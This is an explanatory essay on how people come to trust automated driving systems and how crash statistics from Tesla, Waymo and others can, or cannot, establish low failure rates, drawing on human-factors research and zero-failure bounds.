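# Trust, Market Enthusiasm and Safety Incidents in Automated Systems

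## What trust and reliability mean, and whose trust is at issue

Automated systems now steer cars, fly aircraft and carry out office work, and the people around them have to decide how far to depend on them. Researchers have studied that decision for decades, mostly in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines. They describe two mistakes people make, which are depending on a machine too much and depending on it too little.

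Cars seem to show both at once. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, gave 29 volunteers the use of Volvos that could steer and control their own speed on highways, as long as the driver kept watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than with it off, and that one group spent over 30% of its time with the system on doing such things. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults say they would be uncomfortable riding in a car with no driver at all. Discomfort is weaker than refusal, and the wording of the question matters a good deal. In Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), 56% said they were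 unlikely to try a self-driving taxi, while a later survey in Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* found 55% open to using one.

The Volvo drivers and the reluctant public are mostly different people judging different machines, so the contrast between them doesn't show that anyone is wrong. Showing that would require knowing how often each machine fails and how much of its record each person has seen.

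### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliability is how often a system fails per unit of use (per mile, trip or task) under stated conditions. A failure rate measured on dry suburban streets is weak evidence of how the system will perform in snow at night. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Two crashes can get the same news coverage whether they happened over 10,000 miles or 10 million, but the failure rate is a thousand times higher in the first case.

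Trust is a person's attitude toward a system. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something at stake. Reliance is behaviour, such as handing over a task or ceasing to check it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

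Behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to trust. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton gave 60 students an alarm that told them when to check a hidden window in a mining game. The alarm came in four versions that were equally good at telling a full cart from an empty one but had false-alarm rates ranging from 3% to 15%. The students checked after about 97% of alarms, whichever version they had. They lost very little by checking needlessly, so their compliance is weak evidence of how much they trusted the alarm.

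Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. On the diagonal the two match. Above the diagonal is overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, and below it is distrust. But a person can sit near the diagonal on average and still go badly wrong in a particular case, which is why the framework has two further properties:

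- Resolution is how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones. A driver who feels about equally safe in a car that errs every 1,000 miles and in one that errs every 100,000 has poor resolution.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to one part of the system or one moment. With high functional specificity, a driver can trust the lane-keeping without also trusting the braking. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust drops when fog comes down and the cameras see less.

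The usual terms for the results of poor calibration are misuse and disuse, which come from the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

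Parasuraman and Riley argue that false alarms are a common cause of disuse because designers forget how rare the real condition is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangerous faults and sounds wrongly on 1% of normal checks. If one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, then 10,000 checks produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones. An operator who learns to ignore that detector is responding sensibly, despite its 99% detection rate. Parasuraman and Riley also place some blame on designers and managers who automate a job without due regard for how this will affect the performance of the people left working alongside the machine. They call this "abuse", and it can promote both misuse and disuse.

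### Driver assistance and driverless systems

The standard scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The important boundary lies between Level 2 and Level 3: systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates vehicle safety in the United States, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* condenses Level 2 to "You drive, you monitor." The car steers, brakes and accelerates continuously, and the human remains fully responsible. This is driver assistance. At Level 4 the system drives within a limited service area and the human is a passenger. This is a driverless system, and robotaxis such as those of Waymo and Zoox, which Marketplace's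 *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) counts in over a dozen cities, belong here. (At Level 3 the system drives but a person must take over on request, and Level 5 has no limits on where the system can drive.)

A person using Level 2 features is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals, according to the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Yet 22% of Americans expected such features to drive the car unsupervised, according to a survey described in Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Some advertising encourages this misunderstanding. At a federal hearing in March 2026, the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed, according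 to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*.

That hearing concerned two crashes in 2024 involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The cars hit stationary vehicles, and three people died in total. Neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that one driver was probably looking at a navigation display and the other was intoxicated and using a phone. The NTSB listed the drivers' overreliance as a contributing factor and criticised the driver monitoring for failing to detect glances away from the road. Ford replied that the investigators had found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise.

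Ford and the NTSB can both be right. At Level 2, the car and the driver are supposed to catch each other's errors, so a failure is a failure of the two combined. This makes both crashes and crash-free miles hard to interpret. A million miles without a crash shows how the car performs with a human driver, but not how it would perform alone. The crash count also leaves out the times a driver brakes in time to correct the car. The NTSB noted that there is no federal requirement for these systems to record data during a crash. A Level 4 crash is more direct evidence about the system because no supervising driver shared the task, although someone else on the road may still have caused it.

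The Ford crashes also show why specificity matters. The NTSB's vice chair, Michael Graham, said that some of these systems have difficulty detecting stationary objects, and that carmakers tell drivers this only in the owner's manual. A driver who has watched a car hold its lane for six months has good evidence about its lane-keeping, but perhaps none about how it responds to stopped vehicles. If they trust the whole car, they are also trusting it to do something they haven't tested.

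### Four groups and what each one sees

Users operate the system or ride in it, and they see little beyond their own trips. They gain time and an easier journey if it works, but they may be hurt if it fails. At Level 2 they may also be blamed. The driver in one of the Ford crashes, in Philadelphia, was later charged with DUI homicide.

The public, everyone who shares the road without using the system, mostly knows it through news reports. A few cities are different. In San Francisco, where the cars are a familiar sight, more voters view them positively than negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The public benefits indirectly, through safer streets, if the cars turn out to be safer. Its risks include losing work and being injured by a machine that the victim never chose to use. Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust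 Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California San Diego analysed answers from 4,631 American adults in late 2021 and found that 85% expected job losses among ride-hailing and delivery drivers. Someone can dislike driverless cars for that reason while believing that they drive well.

Investors rely on company announcements, growth figures, share prices and whatever incidents become public. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake but can gain many times that amount, so a high share price is a poor measure of belief in safety. Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion with a working system and nothing without one. Leaving aside interest and any premium for risk, a price of $3 billion implies a 30% chance of success, so investors can pay that price even if they think the system will probably fail.

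Managers decide when to launch, expand or stop. They see the most information, including the mileage, the incidents (events in which the system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits) and the near misses (events that could have caused harm but by chance did not). They also control much of what everyone else sees. If the system works, they gain revenue and a lead over rivals. If it doesn't, they can lose their permits, their jobs or the company. Delay sets them back now, whereas the incident it would prevent might never happen anyway.

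These views can differ widely. A hypothetical driverless fleet that covers 50 million miles in a year and makes a dangerous error every 500,000 miles would make 100 errors, of which, say, five end in crashes and 95 are near misses.

| Group | What it sees in the year | What it can reasonably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A regular passenger rides 1,000 miles, with a 99.8% chance of meeting no error | "It has never gone wrong with me in it" |
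| Public | A crash or two in the news, with no mileage attached | "These cars crash, and nobody has told me how often" |
| Investors | Five crashes, and trips growing quickly | "Customers keep coming in spite of the crashes" |
| Managers | 100 errors over 50 million miles | "One dangerous error per 500,000 miles, and luck kept most of them harmless" |

The passenger has very little information, though nobody in the table has reasoned badly. In a fleet ten times worse, the same 1,000 miles would still pass without an error 98% of the time, so the passenger can hardly tell the two fleets apart after a year of smooth rides.

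People who agree on the chance that a robotaxi trip goes badly can still give opposite answers to a survey about robotaxis, because they stand to gain and lose different amounts. Let q be that chance, G what a person gains when the trip goes well, and L what they lose when it goes badly. Relying on the system is worth it when (1 − q)G > qL, or equivalently when q < G / (G + L). A commuter who gets an hour back has a larger G than someone who enjoys driving, so for the same L the commuter can accept a larger q. A pedestrian gets nothing from the trip, so G is zero and no failure rate above zero is worth accepting.

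### When trust outruns reliability

Lee and See measure overtrust against the system's true capability. This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides how often the machine will fail. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications that compared people's trust with a system's known or stated ability. All of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. On a real road, nobody knows the true failure rate of a new system. IIHS president David Harkey said in July 2026 that driverless cars had covered too few miles for researchers to call them safe or unsafe (WTOP News, *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*, 2026).

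A usable test therefore has to use the evidence available at the time. Trust exceeds reliability when the available failure data can't support it, even if the system later proves safe. Suppose two managers each remove the human safety drivers from their fleets after the same few thousand miles without an incident. One fleet turns out to be excellent and the other kills someone. Both managers had the same grounds for confidence, so the result of the test is the same for both.

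Trust can rest on more than failure counts. Lee and See list three grounds for it: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). It seems reasonable for an engineer to trust a new brake before anyone has driven a mile with it, because the physics is well understood. This reasoning is much less convincing for a car that has to interpret an open street, because an engineer can't list in advance everything it will meet. Understanding how such a car works gives a reason to expect good performance, but failure data are still needed to check that expectation.

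The evidence available also depends on who is judging the system. A passenger can use only published figures, while a manager has the internal logs and can't rely on a clean public record if those logs show problems.

By this test the Volvo drivers trusted too much, to the extent that their inattention reflected trust. Level 2 crash records come from cars that a human was supposed to be supervising, so they can't justify leaving the car unsupervised. Even with supervision, the measured benefit is doubtful. Harkey says that partial automation can improve safety, but his colleague Jessica Jermakian, who runs vehicle research at IIHS, says in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute's data show no benefit from lane centring and adaptive cruise control, and more distraction. Her statement should probably carry more weight, because it is the one about measured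 results. People who would rather not ride in a robotaxi pass the test easily, since they claim very little. They would be guilty of disuse only if the cars were as good as their makers hope, and the cars haven't driven enough miles to settle that.

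## How much use it takes to measure a low failure rate

The number of miles needed to establish whether driverless cars are safe depends on the kind of failure. Minor scrapes happen often enough for a fleet to count them within months. Deaths are so rare that a small fleet could drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than the human drivers around it. A clean record that is good evidence about scrapes can therefore be almost useless for estimating the risk of death.

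### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system has the same chance λ of failing in each mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving m miles without a failure is (1 − λ)^m, which is almost exactly e^(−λm) when λ is small. A fleet that averages one crash per 100,000 miles has a 37% chance of driving its next 100,000 miles without one.

Someone looking at a clean record has the opposite problem, because they know m and want to know λ. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which such a clean record would have been only 5% likely. Setting e^(−λm) = 0.05 gives λm = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so the 95% upper bound is

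λ ≤ 3/m

A record of 300,000 miles without a failure supports the claim that a system's failure rate is at most one per 100,000 miles. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the claim is true.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers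 would take ten times as many miles.

### Counting what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation considers only the miles driven. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) worked out how far the required mileage falls if evidence from before the road tests also counts. Their Bayesian approach starts from a degree of confidence and revises it as evidence comes in.

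Bayesian methods normally require a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has grounds for that much detail about a new car, and when there are few or no failures to learn from, the made-up probabilities can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. An engineer might say only "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver." Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method is called conservative because it uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the car's safety after a given number of miles without failure. In this example, it assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because failure-free driving takes longer to rule that out than to rule out a more dangerous car.

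In odds, 90% confidence is 9 to 1 and the 95% target is 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. If p is the human death rate, a car at that rate gets through n miles without a death with probability e^(−pn), and a car 100 times safer does so with probability e^(−pn/100). Dividing the safer car's probability by the other's shows that n clean miles multiply the odds by e^(0.99pn), which reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles. For an engineer who starts with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 171. That takes 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure.

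So the reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior confidence, and someone who starts at 95% needs no miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes what could justify that confidence. A car might have a simple backup system that can stop it safely without using machine learning, and engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. Simulated driving would add some support. The starting figure should also reflect how many similar systems proved free of dangerous faults after passing similar checks.

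That last kind of evidence is scarce for driverless cars, because so few designs have been on the road for long. It also seems hard to justify being 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers before it has driven on a public road. A company with unusually good engineering evidence could probably defend the 69 million figure, but an outsider who can't inspect that evidence has little reason to use the figure.

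### Tesla's clean records

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and later began offering rides without them. On an earnings call in July 2026, its vice president of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the unsupervised cars had recorded "zero notable incidents over 380,000 miles", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. He said any reported incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla. He also took the record as proof that cameras are enough for safe driving, without the laser sensors that Waymo uses.

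With 380,000 clean miles, the bound is one notable incident per 127,000 miles. Typical drivers have one minor collision per 229,000 miles, according to Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report, as cited in EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). If "notable" means at least as serious as a minor collision, the record is compatible with a fleet that crashes 1.8 times as often as typical drivers. A fleet as good as typical drivers would average 1.7 minor collisions over that distance and would have none 19% of the time. Tesla needed about 690,000 clean miles to show that its cars were better than typical drivers, so the record was too short to prove anything about cameras.

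How much the record shows also depends heavily on what "notable" means. If it means a crash with an injury, a clean record is even easier to get. Live in the Future, a little-known website, used a benchmark of 2.78 such crashes per million miles and found that human drivers would have a 35% chance of having none over the same distance. If "notable" covers every contact, the record wasn't clean, as Elluswamy's own remark about stationary cars implies.

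Tesla's earlier record, mostly from cars with monitors on board, looked much worse. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) counts 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000. Human drivers at the average rate Tesla gives would have had three or four minor collisions over that distance, so luck is unlikely to explain 14. But some of the gap must come from Tesla having to report contacts that many drivers would never mention. Tesla didn't answer requests for comment from Fortune (2026).

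In October Tesla published a safety report with eight times the mileage. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that the robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles (5 million km) between 22 January and 18 October with no safety employee on board. Tesla counted no injuries caused by a robotaxi, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with an airbag deployment and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist. The table applies the formula to each of these zeros and adds deaths at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

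| Event, over 3.1 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Chance that human drivers would also have none | Worst rate compatible with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9.1 | 0.01% | One-third of the human rate |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% | Three-quarters of the human rate |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% | 6 times the human rate |
| Death | 0.03 | 97% | 89 times the human rate |

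If Tesla's estimates are right, the injury result is strong, because drivers of average ability would match it about once in 9,000 tries. They would match the airbag result about once in 60. The clean record with pedestrians and cyclists proves nothing yet, since ordinary drivers would probably have had a clean record too. The absence of deaths is even weaker evidence, since a fleet ten times deadlier than human drivers would have had about a 71% chance of driving those miles without killing anyone.

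How much the injury and airbag results prove depends on the human estimates. If the true expectations were half as large, the injury record would still have only about a 1% chance of arising by luck, but the airbag record would have a 13% chance and would prove little.

The injury estimate is open to some doubt. Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Its notes say it excluded one crash for this reason, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. Tesla's figure of 9.1 injury crashes for human drivers works out at 2.9 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla drove two-thirds of its miles, is 3.25, and it includes every injury crash a driver is involved in, regardless of who hit whom. The two rates are close enough to suggest, though not to prove, that Tesla compared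 the crashes its cars started with all the crashes human drivers have. Adding the excluded crash back would give the robotaxis one injury crash against 9.1 for human drivers. If it was the only such crash, the data still rule out a robotaxi rate worse than about half the human rate.

The federal filings cover more than Tesla's report. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of data that NHTSA released in November, counts 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, up from 22 in July. Most of the crashes were trivial, and the median speed before the crash was 1 mph. In one, a Cybercab (Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi) carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a kerb.

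Dividing those 43 reports by 3.1 million miles doesn't give a crash rate, because the reports include cars with safety monitors and the mileage excludes them. Tesla's report also leaves out its Cybercab test cars, which have steering wheels and human test drivers. Those cars had four crashes in September, one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia and two others with minor injuries. Tesla withheld the written accounts of all four as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, the cars did wrong.

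### Waymo's longer record

Waymo has driven far enough that its safety case no longer depends on an absence of crashes. It passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and Waymo's safety page counts 271.3 million by the end of June. Over that distance, its published rates imply about 180 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Chance might move a count of 180 by about 15% in either direction, which is far smaller than the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

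Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the evidence is much stronger in some of these cities than in others. Its benchmark predicts about 10 serious crashes for human drivers in Los Angeles, so they would have almost no chance of having none. It predicts 3.6 in Austin, which gives them a 3% chance, and only 1.9 in Atlanta, which gives them a 15% chance. When Waymo (2026) first published results for Atlanta, it claimed statistical significance for its airbag and injury figures there, but not for the absence of serious crashes.

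All of these numbers are Waymo's own. The newest peer-reviewed comparison (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. The largest reduction it found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo says its safety page uses the same methods as the published papers, and it releases the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation.

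*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the insurers' institute IIHS did its own count. Its researchers took the crash reports that several companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and events that weren't really crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

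The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's headline figures, mainly because it includes crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81% fewer, close to Waymo's own 82%. Two groups with different interests reached nearly the same answer, which is probably the best reason to believe it. They weren't fully independent, since IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because none of them volunteers its driverless mileage in a form IIHS could use.

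Harkey, the IIHS president, said driverless cars had covered too few miles for a verdict, but in the same month he said of this study that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers." The two statements are consistent if the first is about driverless cars in general and the second is about Waymo's cars in four cities. Their crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where they had driven relatively little.

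Even Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Its 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock said was needed, but their figure assumes that no deaths occur and the car doesn't change.

### The school buses

A fleet can have a very low average failure rate and still make the same dangerous mistake repeatedly. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped buses. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin case, the car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing.

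That December, Waymo announced a software recall of over 3,000 vehicles and said it had finished installing the fix by mid-November. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the violations had happened after Waymo declared the work complete.

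These violations don't appear in the injury figures unless a car hits someone. Even as a rate per mile they would look harmless, because 25 violations in 200 million miles is one per 8 million. The risk to a child getting off a bus depends instead on how often a Waymo fails to stop when it meets a stopped school bus. The zero-failure bound applies to encounters as well as miles, so showing that the cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 would take about 3,000 observed encounters without a violation. Miles driven at night or in August, when few school buses are running, add little to that count, and a passenger who never meets a school bus would have no reason to suspect a problem.

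Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a related complaint that combined safety figures can serve as public relations, playing down unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The school bus violations support his point about unusual cases, but an 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be a large benefit even if Waymo were at fault in every violation.

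### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same while the miles accumulate, but driverless cars receive frequent software updates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system might keep the overall failure rate steady while the main software changes. They call this a first approximation, because new software can fail in ways that the backup handles less well. After a major update, the cautious assumption is that the earlier miles are weak evidence of the car's current failure rate.

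How long it takes to test a new software version depends on the type of failure. Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At its benchmark rate for serious-injury crashes, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse than human drivers, which would take less than four weeks. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles, which would take well over a year, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again before then.

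New places and weather cause a similar problem. Of Tesla's 3.1 million miles, only about 160,000 were in Florida and 113,000 were in rain. At the injury rate Tesla expects of human drivers, the chance of no injuries would be 62% over the Florida miles and 72% over the rain miles. Tesla's national total therefore strongly supports a safety claim about Austin but only weakly supports one about Miami in a storm.

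Human crash rates also vary by place. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with 2 injury crashes per million miles would have 70% fewer than human drivers in San Francisco but slightly more than those in Phoenix. Waymo therefore advises against comparing its cars with a national average. It adjusts its benchmarks to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The benchmarks also exclude freeways, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

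A company may also have remote operators helping its cars. Tesla includes crashes in which a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, argues that the federal reports show five interventions by remote operators and that these cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4. Tesla is right to include these crashes, but the record therefore describes the cars and their operators together. If Tesla adds cars faster than it adds operators, each car will get less help, and the earlier miles will be less useful for predicting how the larger fleet will perform.

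Comparing raw crash counts would make Waymo's robotaxis look far too dangerous, because human drivers report fewer of their crashes. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, and in 41% of its reported collisions the speed of the vehicles changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, including about 32% of those with injuries, according to a national estimate that may not hold in every city. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for those unreported crashes. Its own injury rate is 82% lower than the corrected human rate, and would still be about 74% lower without the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

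Comparisons of crash rates can mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts vehicles. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in such a crash, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Using the first makes the robotaxis look about 1.8 times worse than they are.

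Tesla concedes that unreported crashes and gaps in the federal data could make its US average too high or too low, but it maintains that its software improves safety despite these limits. This defence is reasonable when the measured difference is large and the record is long. It would not have helped in July 2026, when the record was too short to show any difference.

Waymo's critics also object that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so beating it may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, which is the standard way to judge a new safety technology. It also points to work with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of latest-generation cars, so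 newer equipment explains very little of the difference. The objection about distracted drivers is harder to answer. Waymo says the available data don't show how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate.

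## How users come to trust a system that rarely fails

A company with a large fleet can eventually measure a low failure rate, but a user can judge only from their own trips, nearly all of which go well. As good trips accumulate, the user trusts the system more and checks it less. They then notice fewer of its failures, which makes the system seem even more reliable, and they aren't ready when a serious failure occurs. Human-factors researchers call this decline in checking "complacency". Several of the steps are fairly sensible responses to what the user has seen, although the word sounds like a criticism.

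### What a flawless year is worth

Suppose someone takes 500 trips a year in a driverless car that fails once in 10,000 trips. Their chance of a year without a failure is 0.9999^500, or 95%. In a car that fails ten times as often, the chance is 0.999^500, or 61%. Most users of either car will therefore experience no failures that year.

A flawless year is only about 1.6 times as likely in the better car as in the worse one, so a user who began by thinking the two equally likely should end the year about 60% sure of having the better one. An operator with 20,000 such users runs about 27,000 trips a day and would expect about three daily failures if it had the better car and 27 if it had the worse one, so it could tell almost at once which it had.

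A user who reasoned perfectly from their own trips would lose trust much faster than they gained it. A single failure should change their mind much more than the flawless year did, because any given trip is ten times as likely to fail in the worse car. One failure therefore multiplies the odds of having that car by ten. It would take about 2,560 flawless trips, or about five years' worth, to return the odds to what they were before the failure.

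People don't seem to learn about rare events this way. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered volunteers pairs of gambles. In one pair, they could lose 3 for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the volunteers who read the odds, 36% took the chance, compared with 72% of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons to see what came up.

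Much of the difference arises because the volunteers sampled so little. They typically pressed about 15 times across both options, and someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. A passenger who has taken 500 trips is even less likely to have seen the failure in the example, because it is a thousand times rarer than the volunteers' loss and 500 trips is only about 70 times as many as seven tries.

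### How quickly trust rises

Users' trust in an automated system can rise substantially within 15 minutes. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) had 30 people who had never used a Level 3 car drive a Mercedes EQS on a German motorway. The car's Drive Pilot system drives in traffic at up to 60 km/h, and drivers may look away until it signals them to take over. The volunteers watched a two-minute video about the system and filled in a questionnaire before and after driving. Their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a scale from 1 to 7.

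The volunteers had each switched the system on about five times, for an average of 3.2 minutes at a time. That comes to about 16 minutes and, at 60 km/h, no more than 16 km. By the zero-failure bound, driving that distance without a failure is compatible with a failure every 6 km. The volunteers also saw how the system behaved, which is a reasonable ground for some extra trust, but they learned almost nothing about rare failures.

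The volunteers also rated their eyes as less important for controlling the car after the drive (5.23, down from 6.23). This isn't necessarily a mistake at Level 3, but the same change would be dangerous at Level 2. Nine of the 30 still felt they had to monitor the car, and they expected the feeling to wear off with practice. Most of the volunteers already liked technology, and the experiment had no comparison group, so the size of the rise may not carry over to other drivers.

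A failure doesn't necessarily undo the gain in trust. During practice in a German driving-simulator experiment, 31 people experienced a malfunction in which the car signalled, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. About half of them experienced another midway through the main drive. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a 7-point scale, but was back at 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. After the last one it was 5.99, compared with 5.72 in the group without a malfunction on that drive. That difference could easily be chance. A request to take over the wheel caused a similarly short dip. A second request near the end of the session left trust lower at the final measurement.

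These drivers regained their trust within minutes of a failure that, by the arithmetic above, should take thousands of failure-free trips to offset. Their quick recovery was partly justified, because the car had stopped safely both times, which was evidence that its fallback worked. In a follow-up with 47 people, some volunteers learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and practised one. Their trust hardly changed when a malfunction occurred (5.75 to 5.67), while trust among those without the briefing fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The experiment can't show whether the briefed drivers had already allowed for the failure, which would be good, or had learned to dismiss failures in general, which would be less good.

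### From trust to less checking

Drivers who rely on automation may eat or groom themselves at the wheel, as the Volvo drivers did, and other IIHS research shows that this reliance can grow over time. In a study published in 2021, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for a month. Drivers whose cars had lane centring were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at phones or taking both hands off the wheel.

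In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of partial automation, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three are Level 2 systems that work most of the time, so a run of successes can't fully explain the differences. How each company designs and advertises its system probably also matters. Super Cruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

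Checking an automated system less causes harm when the system misses something. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog essay, cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Volunteers with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while volunteers with no aid missed 3%.

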